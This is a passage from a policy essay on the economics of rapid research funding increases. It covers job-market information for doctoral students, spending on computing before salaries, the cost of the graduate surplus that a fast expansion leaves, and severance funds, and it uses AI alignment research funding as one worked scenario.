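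Students who know their job prospects can make better choices, and informing them is inexpensive. In *Chasing the Academic Dream*, Ganguli, Gaulé and Čugalj (2022) gave randomly chosen doctoral students information about the academic job market. The students became more realistic about their prospects, and some changed their career preferences, but the study found no effect on their jobs two years later. They had already chosen their field when they received the information, so it might do more for people who haven't yet enrolled.

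The usual figure that departments publish, the number of recent graduates who found research jobs, can also make a boom worse. It looks best at the height of a surge, and students who trust it will behave like those in the cobweb model. The funder can calculate a more useful figure by comparing the number of people now in training with the number of posts its planned budget will support when they finish.

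Broader skills help graduates who choose a field despite the risk of a surplus. According to ITIF's *Don't Push STEM Talent Out* (2026), 65 per cent of new American doctorates in biology took a postdoc in 2024, compared with 25.1 per cent in computing, where companies hire a much larger share of graduates. A government could make a biology doctorate more like one in computing by paying for training in statistics or software, though this takes time from research.

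Some students may not need to finish a doctorate. One academic told Undark (2025) that a master's degree is more than enough for most jobs outside universities. A funder could let students leave after two years with a recognised qualification, which would give them an alternative to finishing if the budget changed. But the economist Donna Ginther warned in the same article that fewer doctorates could damage future growth, because discoveries take a decade or two to reach the market.

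### Buying equipment before people

Early in a surge, extra spending on salaries mostly raises pay. Equipment and computing make existing scientists more productive without adding trainees, but they can still create a surplus if people are needed to run them. In *Double research funding?*, Jaffe warned the National Science Foundation not to repeat the doubling of the NIH budget, during which laboratories expanded and trained more scientists.

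Rented computing is safer than a building because the funder can stop paying for it. In the alignment scenario, a government could spend most of its extra $400 million on computing in the first year and move the money to salaries as new researchers qualify. This works only if 1,000 researchers can use that much computing well.

A funder can also pay companies or universities to release trained staff for two or three years. Because these people have jobs to return to, few are left without work when the surge ends. Their usual employers do less research in the meantime, as Goolsbee's argument about crowding out implies.

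### When speed is worth a surplus

Expanding slowly delays results, which matters when they are urgent. In the earlier accelerator example, doubling in five years instead of ten brought 25,000 extra scientist-years of research, at $4,000 each in disruption, but left 4,250 more graduates without posts. Paying each of them $100,000 to retrain and make up for lost earnings would cost $425 million, or $17,000 per extra scientist-year. With disruption included, each extra scientist-year would cost about $21,000 on top of salaries. A government that wouldn't pay this much probably has no urgent need for the research. If it would pay but doesn't compensate the graduates, they bear the cost of retraining and lost earnings.

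Rapid funding increases are poorly suited to most medical research. The benefits take many years to arrive, and the investigators in short supply take a decade to train, so a sudden surge speeds up research less than the budget suggests. An epidemic is different because scientists who already have the right skills can change projects within weeks. High pay for a year or two is then a reasonable way to attract them, and they can return to their previous work afterwards.

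Defence projects often have a deadline and a natural end. NASA's administrator foresaw that the agency's staffing would peak, so the government could have written severance pay into the Apollo contracts. Severance pay would also have been more dependable than the retraining the government offered in 1971.

The case for expanding quickly is strongest in alignment if the next few years matter most for AI safety. New doctoral students would graduate too late to help much, so a funder with that view should fund experienced researchers, computing and short fellowships. If the funder expects to need researchers for decades, doctorates are a better investment, and a steady intake matters more than the size of the first year's budget.

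Some surplus is likely even if the budget holds, because AI agents may take over junior work. In the alignment scenario, 2,000 people would have to leave after the cut. Giving each of them six months' pay, at $200,000 a year, would cost $200 million, or $50 million from each year of a four-year surge. Many would find work in the AI industry at once, so a fund that paid only people without a new job would need much less. The funder has to set the money aside while its budget is still large.
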